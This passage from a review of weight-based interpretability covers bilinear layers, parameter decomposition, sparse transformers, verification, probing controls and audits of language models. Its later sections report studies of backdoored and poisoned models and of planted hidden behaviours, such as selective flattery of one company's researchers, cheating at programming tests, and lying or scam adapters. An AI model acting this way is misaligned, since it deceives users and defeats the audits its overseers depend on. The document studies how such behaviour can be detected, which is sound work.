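The relu neurons in an MLP are another obstacle, because which neurons are active changes with the input. A bilinear layer avoids this by multiplying two linear functions of the input:

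g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, so a table of the weights on those pairs describes the layer completely. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, break these tables down into eigenvectors. For any chosen output direction, the layer computes

λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

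where the eigenvectors eᵢ are at right angles and the eigenvalues λᵢ can be positive or negative.

For example, an output with W = (1, 1) and V = (1, −1) computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂². The matrix of this quadratic form has eigenvectors (1, 0), with eigenvalue 1, and (0, 1), with eigenvalue −1. The output increases with the magnitude of x₁ and decreases with the magnitude of x₂. This description holds for every input, and we obtained it without running the layer on any data.

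Pearce and colleagues report that a few eigenvectors often capture most of a layer's behaviour in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models, and that these eigenvectors are interpretable. They also say bilinear layers perform competitively with ordinary ones. The earlier paper *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) found that weight decay and adding noise during training make the features easier to interpret.

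But the eigenvectors describe one layer at a time. Two bilinear layers in a row compute products of four inputs, three layers compute products of eight, and the tables soon become too large to write down. Reading a middle layer also depends on knowing what its inputs mean. The method doesn't apply to existing models with ReLU or similar neurons unless someone retrains them with bilinear layers.

### Splitting the weights into components

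Parameter decomposition works on existing models and doesn't require directions to be at right angles. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets out three conditions for splitting a network's weights into components. The components should add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each should be as simple as possible. The idea is that a network has separate mechanisms, such as one for closing brackets and one for choosing pronouns, and that most are irrelevant to any given input.

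Their first method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings, so in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced it with one that requires less computation. The two methods recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some that were spread over several neurons and some that worked on features in superposition. Other researchers used this approach to find induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, in a transformer trained on a toy version of that task.

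Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small language model. They split each weight matrix into a sum of components uvᵀ, each of which detects one direction in its input and writes another to its output. These are like the terms of a singular value decomposition, except that there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. A separate transformer uses the model's internal activity to give each component an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. Components with g = 1 must stay, while those with g = 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the model's prediction.

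Training minimises five losses together:

- The stochastic reconstruction loss weakens the unimportant components by random amounts and penalises any change in the model's predictions.
- The adversarial reconstruction loss does the same, but an optimiser searches for the most damaging amounts.
- The importance loss adds up gᵖ over all components and tokens, for a positive power p, which keeps the number of important components low.
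- The frequency loss multiplies gᵖ by a logarithm that grows with how often the component is important.
- The remainder loss keeps the components' sum close to the original matrix.

The frequency loss discourages a component from doing two unrelated jobs. Suppose two jobs each arise on 100 tokens. One component doing both would have a frequency loss of 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530, while two separate components would have a total of 2 × 100 × log₂(101), or about 1,332. The importance loss is the same in both cases, so only the frequency loss favours using two components.

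The adversary guards against a decomposition that merely memorises the model's answers. Without it, a decomposition could have a separate component for every training example that reproduces the model's answer to that example and is switched off for all others. This decomposition would pass a test that removes all the unimportant components at once, but would reveal nothing about how the model works. It fails when any combination of the unimportant components can be removed, because its components then interfere with one another.

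### What the decomposition found

Bushnaq and colleagues studied a four-layer model with 67 million weights and decomposed the 28 million outside the embedding. Of the 38,912 components available, about 10,000 were still in use after training, and an average of 205 were important at each token. Many components were active on recognisable kinds of text. In attention layers, components typically spanned several heads, so a table for one head at a time would show only part of each mechanism.

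The decomposition loses a substantial part of the model's ability. The last column below gives the share of the original training run after which the model had the same loss:

| Components kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

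The adversary does much more damage than random weakening. After 20 search steps, it had changed the model's predictions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83 (identical predictions would give 0), and after 320 steps, by 40.2. Some components that the method labels unimportant therefore matter a great deal in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessary, because an adversary can exploit combinations that nobody would use in practice, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

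A case study on closing brackets shows why the test matters. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicted ">" with a probability of 0.547. A search for the smallest set of components that still made this prediction with everything else removed found 14. Removing two of the 14 from the full model lowered the probability to 0.046, so those two contribute. But the set of 14 left out most of the computation. It failed completely against an adversary, and a search that included the adversary kept 162 components for the model's prediction of ">" two symbols earlier, directly after "u".

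Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They chose a component that was active at the start of emoticons and changed the direction it writes, so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked with some side effects, but a LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer. They also acknowledge that they picked an easy case. Still, they used their interpretation of one component to predict the effect of changing the weights, which is one of the tests of understanding from the start of this report.

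### Objections to parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into components, but it also depends on text. The method uses text to train the importance values and to test removals, and researchers label the components by looking at the text on which they are active. If a mechanism never affected the model's output on the text used, training would not favor giving it a component of its own, and its weights could end up in the remainder or spread over other components.

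Superposition is also a problem for the requirement that components add up to the original weights. In the earlier example, a layer copies three features in two dimensions. Three components that each copied one feature would add up to 1.5 times the layer's matrix, so they can't be a decomposition of it. In a LessWrong discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, one commenter objected that superposition means using the same weights for several computations at once. The reply was that a network can have more features than dimensions but cannot have more circuits than weights. On this view, the copying layer has one mechanism that serves all three features. This answer is reasonable, but it means the components needn't match the concepts a person would want to trace.

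The account of how components work together is incomplete too. Bushnaq and colleagues drew graphs of how strongly components influence one another, but they point out that you cannot calculate the model's output from such a graph. A full explanation would also have to specify what happens when several components feed into the same neuron.

The computation required limits how large a model can be fully decomposed in practice. The four-layer model appears to be the largest language model that anyone had fully decomposed by mid-2026. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation by finding only the components for chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large component. They extracted the part of a four-layer transformer that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7 per cent of the computation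 used for its full decomposition. In a 12-layer transformer, they removed and rewired memorised sequences with negligible effects on other inputs. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) ties the components to features in the model's internal activity, which is also meant to make decomposition more scalable.

### Training models to be readable

One can train a model to be less tangled from the start, instead of untangling an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every update. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

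Researchers at OpenAI wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons, and the nonzero weights connecting them. They froze every node outside the circuit at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same loss on general Python code.

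The circuit that the model learned in training for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it has the same design as the made-up bracket head above. An early MLP layer produces one signal that detects any quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

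Freezing everything outside a circuit shows that the circuit is sufficient for the task. When Gao and colleagues instead removed the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance fell severely, so the circuit is also necessary. They caution that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. They chose the three circuits by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work.

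Predicting the model's behavior on new inputs is the more convincing test. In one model, the circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. A long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and the full model did make this mistake. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment also made it close a flat list with too many brackets.

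Even these circuits are hard to find from the weights alone. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and only 9 of these belong to the circuit. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace this circuit without task data. The main components of the list circuit have 283 connections, and other components that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers think this circuit would probably be difficult to trace without task data.

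A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Making a model sparser at a fixed size also makes it less capable. Larger sparse models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the ability of leading dense ones.

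### Do readable models explain ordinary ones?

Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models work alike. Gao and colleagues used a sparse circuit to predict a mistake on long lists, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Both kinds of model also predict largely the same tokens poorly.

But Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that setting nearly all of a network's weights to zero could change which algorithm it uses. Changing how much attention a network used was enough to switch it from one addition algorithm to another, and zeroing most of the weights is a much larger change. Shared mistakes are some evidence that two networks use the same algorithm, but different algorithms can have the same weakness. For example, any method that averages over the text could fail on long lists.

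*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers could be explained individually. This was not true of dense models, including Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model used as a control. Whether single weights can be interpreted therefore depends on how the model was trained.

To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the internal activity of each into that of the other. Training rewarded the pair for making the same predictions when some layers came from one model and some from the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single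 quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

These experiments show that the sparse and dense models represent some of the same information in ways that a bridge can translate. The dense model may still compute that information in different steps, just as Clock and Pizza networks both have circular embeddings but compute their answers differently. A better test would be to use the sparse model's circuit to predict an error that this dense model makes but other dense models of similar ability don't.

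## What can weights not tell us about a model's behaviour?

A network's weights and architecture determine its output for every possible input, but not which inputs it will receive. If a model gives dangerous advice whenever a message mentions a certain drug, how often this happens depends on who uses the model.

### Prompts, documents and tools

A language model's input usually includes much more than the user's question. It can contain a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), retrieved documents and the results of earlier actions. If the retrieved documents change, a model with the same weights can go from giving a right answer to giving a wrong one. The effects of a model's outputs also depend on its surroundings. If it outputs a command to delete a file, the file is deleted only if other software runs the command.

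In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours. Some versions learned from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4, and they show the behaviour when a system prompt tells them they are PRISM-4. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. Even someone who could read these weights perfectly could not tell from them whether anyone will use that name in a prompt, or where the users work.

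But many safety questions don't depend on how often an input occurs. An auditor may want to know whether any input in a certain range leads to a harmful output, and the weights determine the answer. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out a wrong answer in an untested case. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, at any distance and speed within stated limits.

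### Settled by the weights but hard to compute

Such a proof shows whether any input within certain limits produces an output within certain other limits. Each ReLU neuron is either active, in which case it passes its input on, or inactive, in which case it outputs 0. If we fix the state of every neuron, the network becomes a linear function, and we can quickly check whether such an input exists with standard methods. The full problem is hard because the neurons' states can be combined in so many ways.

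We can check whether the earlier two-neuron network, relu(x) − relu(−x), gives an output above 1 for any input from 0 to 1 by going through every combination of active and inactive neurons. If the first neuron is active and the second is inactive, the output is x, which is at most 1. The other three combinations are possible only at x = 0, where the output is 0, so no input in this range gives an output above 1. Two neurons have only four combinations, but ten have 1,024 and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

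Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input makes a network behave in a given way is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed input by running the network, but no known method can quickly find such an input, or show that none exists, for every network. Most computer scientists believe there is no such method.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Solving a puzzle means deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, such as "p or q or r". If true is 1 and false is 0, the expression 1 − relu(1 − p − q − r) equals 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 when none is. Adding up these expressions, one per clause, gives a network whose output can reach the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that was fast for all networks would therefore also solve all these puzzles quickly.

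Networks built from logic puzzles can be much harder to analyse than networks that training produces. The aircraft networks have 300 relu neurons each, but Katz and colleagues' program, also called Reluplex, tried far fewer than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of neuron states. It puts off splitting the problem into cases and narrows the range of values that each neuron can take. If a neuron's input can't be negative within the given limits, the neuron is always active and needs no splitting. After splitting on about 10 per cent of the neurons, the program could often determine the states of the rest. It answered each of eight simple test questions within 93 seconds, while none of five general-purpose solvers answered more than three of them in four hours.

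Some properties still took a long time to check. Proving one of them for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, and the program ran out of time on four more. Computing time can also rise steeply with the range of inputs. For one starting point, proving that small changes to the inputs don't affect the advice took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that the method can still take exponential time in the worst case.

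These networks have only five inputs, all physical quantities such as distance and speed, so it is easy to write "another aircraft is straight ahead" as limits on their values. Nobody knows how to write "the model is deceiving the user" that way. Also, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect every planted behaviour.

### Predicting a property without explaining it

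If a metanetwork can predict a property from a network's weights, the weights contain information about that property. But this information may not show how the network produces the property, and the network may not even use it. Researchers who study activations, the values that neurons take while a network runs, have debated a similar problem for years. They train a small classifier, called a probing classifier (different from the probe inputs discussed earlier), to predict something such as a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations may represent parts of speech, or the classifier may have learned to work them out during its own training.

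Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that every "cat" might count as a verb, and trained the same kind of classifier to predict the tags. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the classifier has to memorise each word's tag. A classifier's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

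A linear classifier trained on activations from ELMo, an early language model, was 97.2 per cent accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent accurate on random tags. The gap between these accuracies, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A classifier with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Because it was also accurate on random tags, its success on real parts of speech is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly changed accuracy on real parts of speech.

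*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on random tags must come from the classifier alone. Activations contain information about which word is present, and a classifier can use this to look up the word's random tag. The paper's own method scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, which would make it look unselective, although its other tests suggested otherwise. Selectivity is therefore an imperfect measure, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property.

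The same control would suit metanetworks. Suppose a metanetwork predicts from an image classifier's weights whether the category that the classifier recognises is an animal. As a control, we assign each category to group A or group B by coin toss and train the metanetwork to predict the group. If it predicts the groups almost as well as it predicted animals, then in both cases it may just be identifying each category and using a memorised label, without having found anything that the animal classifiers have in common. Testing on new categories would help, because the metanetwork has no memorised labels for them and can't predict a coin toss from the weights.

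A different control can deal with confounds such as the training recipe by shuffling labels only among examples that share the confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests classifiers that predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a classifier could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 classifiers in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. In a model zoo, one could similarly shuffle the dataset labels among networks with the same recipe, and any accuracy still above chance would come from the recipe.

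Even with both controls, a correct prediction can come with a wrong account of the network. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Goworek, Hickey and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading language model, the raw weights of small networks trained to play games on a 10 × 10 grid. Astra couldn't run the networks or use any tools. It named the right game 12 times out of 12, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix.

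The researchers then trained networks on three games outside the original test. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up from nine holes and the player hits a mole by reaching it and choosing to stand still. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them and avoiding standing still. The layout is easy to find because a grid square where nothing ever appears is like a pixel that is always 0, so the weights leading out of it stay small. A person can see the same layout in a simple plot of the weights. An auditor would also need to know the rules, which are harder to find.

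Astra did much better with a network for the game Breakout whose weights it had chosen itself rather than training them. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were nonzero. Astra and another model, Claude Opus 5.5, each translated the weights into a Python program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The weights can therefore be enough to explain a network completely if someone has designed it like a program. Ordinary training on the same game leaves nearly all the weights nonzero, so this result may not carry over to trained networks.

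To find out whether a metanetwork has detected part of a mechanism, researchers would have to change the weights and run the altered network. Suppose the metanetwork predicts that a classifier recognises herons. Researchers could reset the weights that most influenced the prediction. If this damages heron recognition much more than resetting the same number of randomly chosen weights does, the metanetwork has probably found something the classifier uses. They could also edit the classifier so that it no longer recognises herons, and check whether the prediction changes.

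A reliable prediction can be enough without an explanation, for example when a public hub screens uploaded models to decide which ones to examine. But the signal a detector relies on may not always accompany the behaviour. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which trains small adapters on a model and examines their geometry, notes that a backdoor (a behaviour set off by a hidden trigger) can be obvious in a model's behaviour but faint in its geometry, or the reverse.

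### Several explanations for one network

Someone who does look for an explanation may find more than one that passes the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether those tests rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to go through all its possible circuits.

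In the first experiment, 85 parts of the network, called circuits, each still computed XOR perfectly when the rest was removed. On average, there were 535.8 ways to label a circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' values. That makes about 45,500 explanations across the 85 circuits.

The second experiment started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could carry out the steps of each. An algorithm passed if changing those neurons' values affected the network's output exactly as changing the corresponding step would affect the algorithm's output. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

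A made-up network shows how this can happen. For inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1, let the output be

½·[relu(a + b) − 2·relu(a + b − 1)] + ½·[relu(a − b) + relu(b − a)]

The first bracket computes XOR as "a or b, but not both", and the second computes it as "a without b, or b without a". If any output above 0.25 counts as 1, either bracket gives the right answers without the other, so each is a perfect circuit with its own algorithm.

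Stricter tests can reject both explanations. If the first bracket were the whole mechanism, deleting its two neurons would destroy the answer, but it doesn't. The first bracket alone also gives an output of 0.5 where the full network gives 1. The explanation that passes both tests is that the network computes XOR in two ways and averages the results. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests of this kind, which would require an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify leaving anything out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

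The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. The median network had 38 explanations of the first kind with two neurons in each hidden layer, and 910,000 with five. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because this leaves fewer spare neurons. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

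XOR has only four input combinations, apart from the small amount of noise added in training, so there are few cases to test an explanation against. A language model receives far more varied inputs, which could rule out many more candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in them should demonstrate it.

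On one view, an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and give the same predictions. This seems reasonable for an audit, as long as the competing explanations agree about the inputs and edits that matter. If they disagree about an input that nobody has tested, the auditor needs to test it.

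### Behaviours nobody has labelled

A metanetwork learns from networks whose properties someone already knows. Atkinson points out that anyone who could establish the property another way would not need the metanetwork. Researchers can plant a property to get labelled examples, but Goel and colleagues found that interpreters trained on one kind of planted change failed on another. Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than training in which a behaviour emerges more diffusely.

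A general-purpose language model might avoid the need for labelled weights. Goworek and colleagues gave such a model, Astra, the weights of two 190-million-parameter language models as plain text and told it that one of the two was poisoned. The poisoned model had learned to produce gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra could read and write files but not run code. It identified the poisoned model in all ten runs when the poisoned text was mixed in throughout training, and in seven of ten when that text came only at the end. Random guessing would get seven or more right about 17 per cent of the time.

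All ten runs in each condition seem to have used the same pair of models, so they don't show how often Astra would succeed with other pairs. Astra also never identified the trigger, and its reasoning was partly wrong. It found that training had changed the embeddings of some rare tokens in the poisoned model but barely changed them in the clean model, and it took these tokens for the trigger. They were more likely a trace of the gibberish, which used tokens from the whole vocabulary.

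A harder test used four adapters for a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. Two gave the model harmless personas, and two made it lie or run a scam. Shown one of each kind, Astra identified the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would do that well about 1 per cent of the time, but the cases reused the same four adapters, and Astra never worked out what the malicious ones did. When shown a harmless adapter and one with a backdoor, it chose correctly in 13 of 32 cases, or 17 of 32 when allowed to reason for longer.

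The backdoored adapters may still contain a detectable trace that Astra missed. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) cites work by Zhong and Raghunathan that used spectral features of weight differences to detect backdoors with high precision.

### How other audits compare

*AuditBench* tests behavioural and activation-based tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 known hidden behaviours. An investigator, itself a language model, questions each model with the help of one tool and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is right. These are some of the average success rates:

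| Tool | What it uses | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Behaviour | 35.5 |
| Generated texts for the model to continue | Behaviour | 58.0 |
| Generated prompts for which the model writes the user's next message | Behaviour | 53.2 |
| Generated prompts with the start of the answer supplied | Behaviour | 51.6 |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | Activations | 22.3 |

Activation-based tools did better than ordinary chat on some models. For models trained on invented documents and given the weaker training against confessing, their average success rate was 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat. For models given the stronger training against confessing, they did worse than chat by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

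An investigator may also fail to use relevant evidence that a tool reveals. When one tool was used on a model that cheats at programming tests, its output pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Investigators would probably have the same problem with a weight-based tool that only marks a model as suspicious.

The results depend heavily on how researchers made the test models. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent on the easiest kind of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which studies medical models with planted biases, behavioural audits succeeded more often on models whose outputs stated the bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. Testing only on such models would favour behavioural audits, so a fair comparison would also need models whose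 outputs don't mention their hidden behaviour.

None of the 13 set-ups in *AuditBench* reads weights, and no study yet seems to compare weights, activations and behaviour on the same models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) comes closest, using seven of the *AuditBench* models. It fine-tunes between 3 and 25 per cent of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour, which then appears more strongly in models that already have it. This difference separated the seven models from Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model, but disappeared when too many parameters were fine-tuned. The method changes the weights but still relies on testing the model's behaviour, and the auditor must already suspect a particular behaviour.

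Weight-based methods have mostly worked with much smaller language models than the 70-billion-parameter ones in *AuditBench*. These are among the largest tests:

| Information sought in the weights | Parameters in the language model |
|---|---|
| The components of the whole model | 67 million |
| Which of two models is poisoned (Goworek and colleagues) | 190 million |
| Which of two adapters is malicious (Goworek and colleagues) | 0.8 billion |
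| The hidden topic of a weight difference (Goel and colleagues) | 8 billion |

Researchers have computed simple statistics, such as singular values, from the weights of models with 8 billion parameters, but these statistics don't identify a particular hidden behaviour. Han and colleagues list scaling to large models as an open question for the field.
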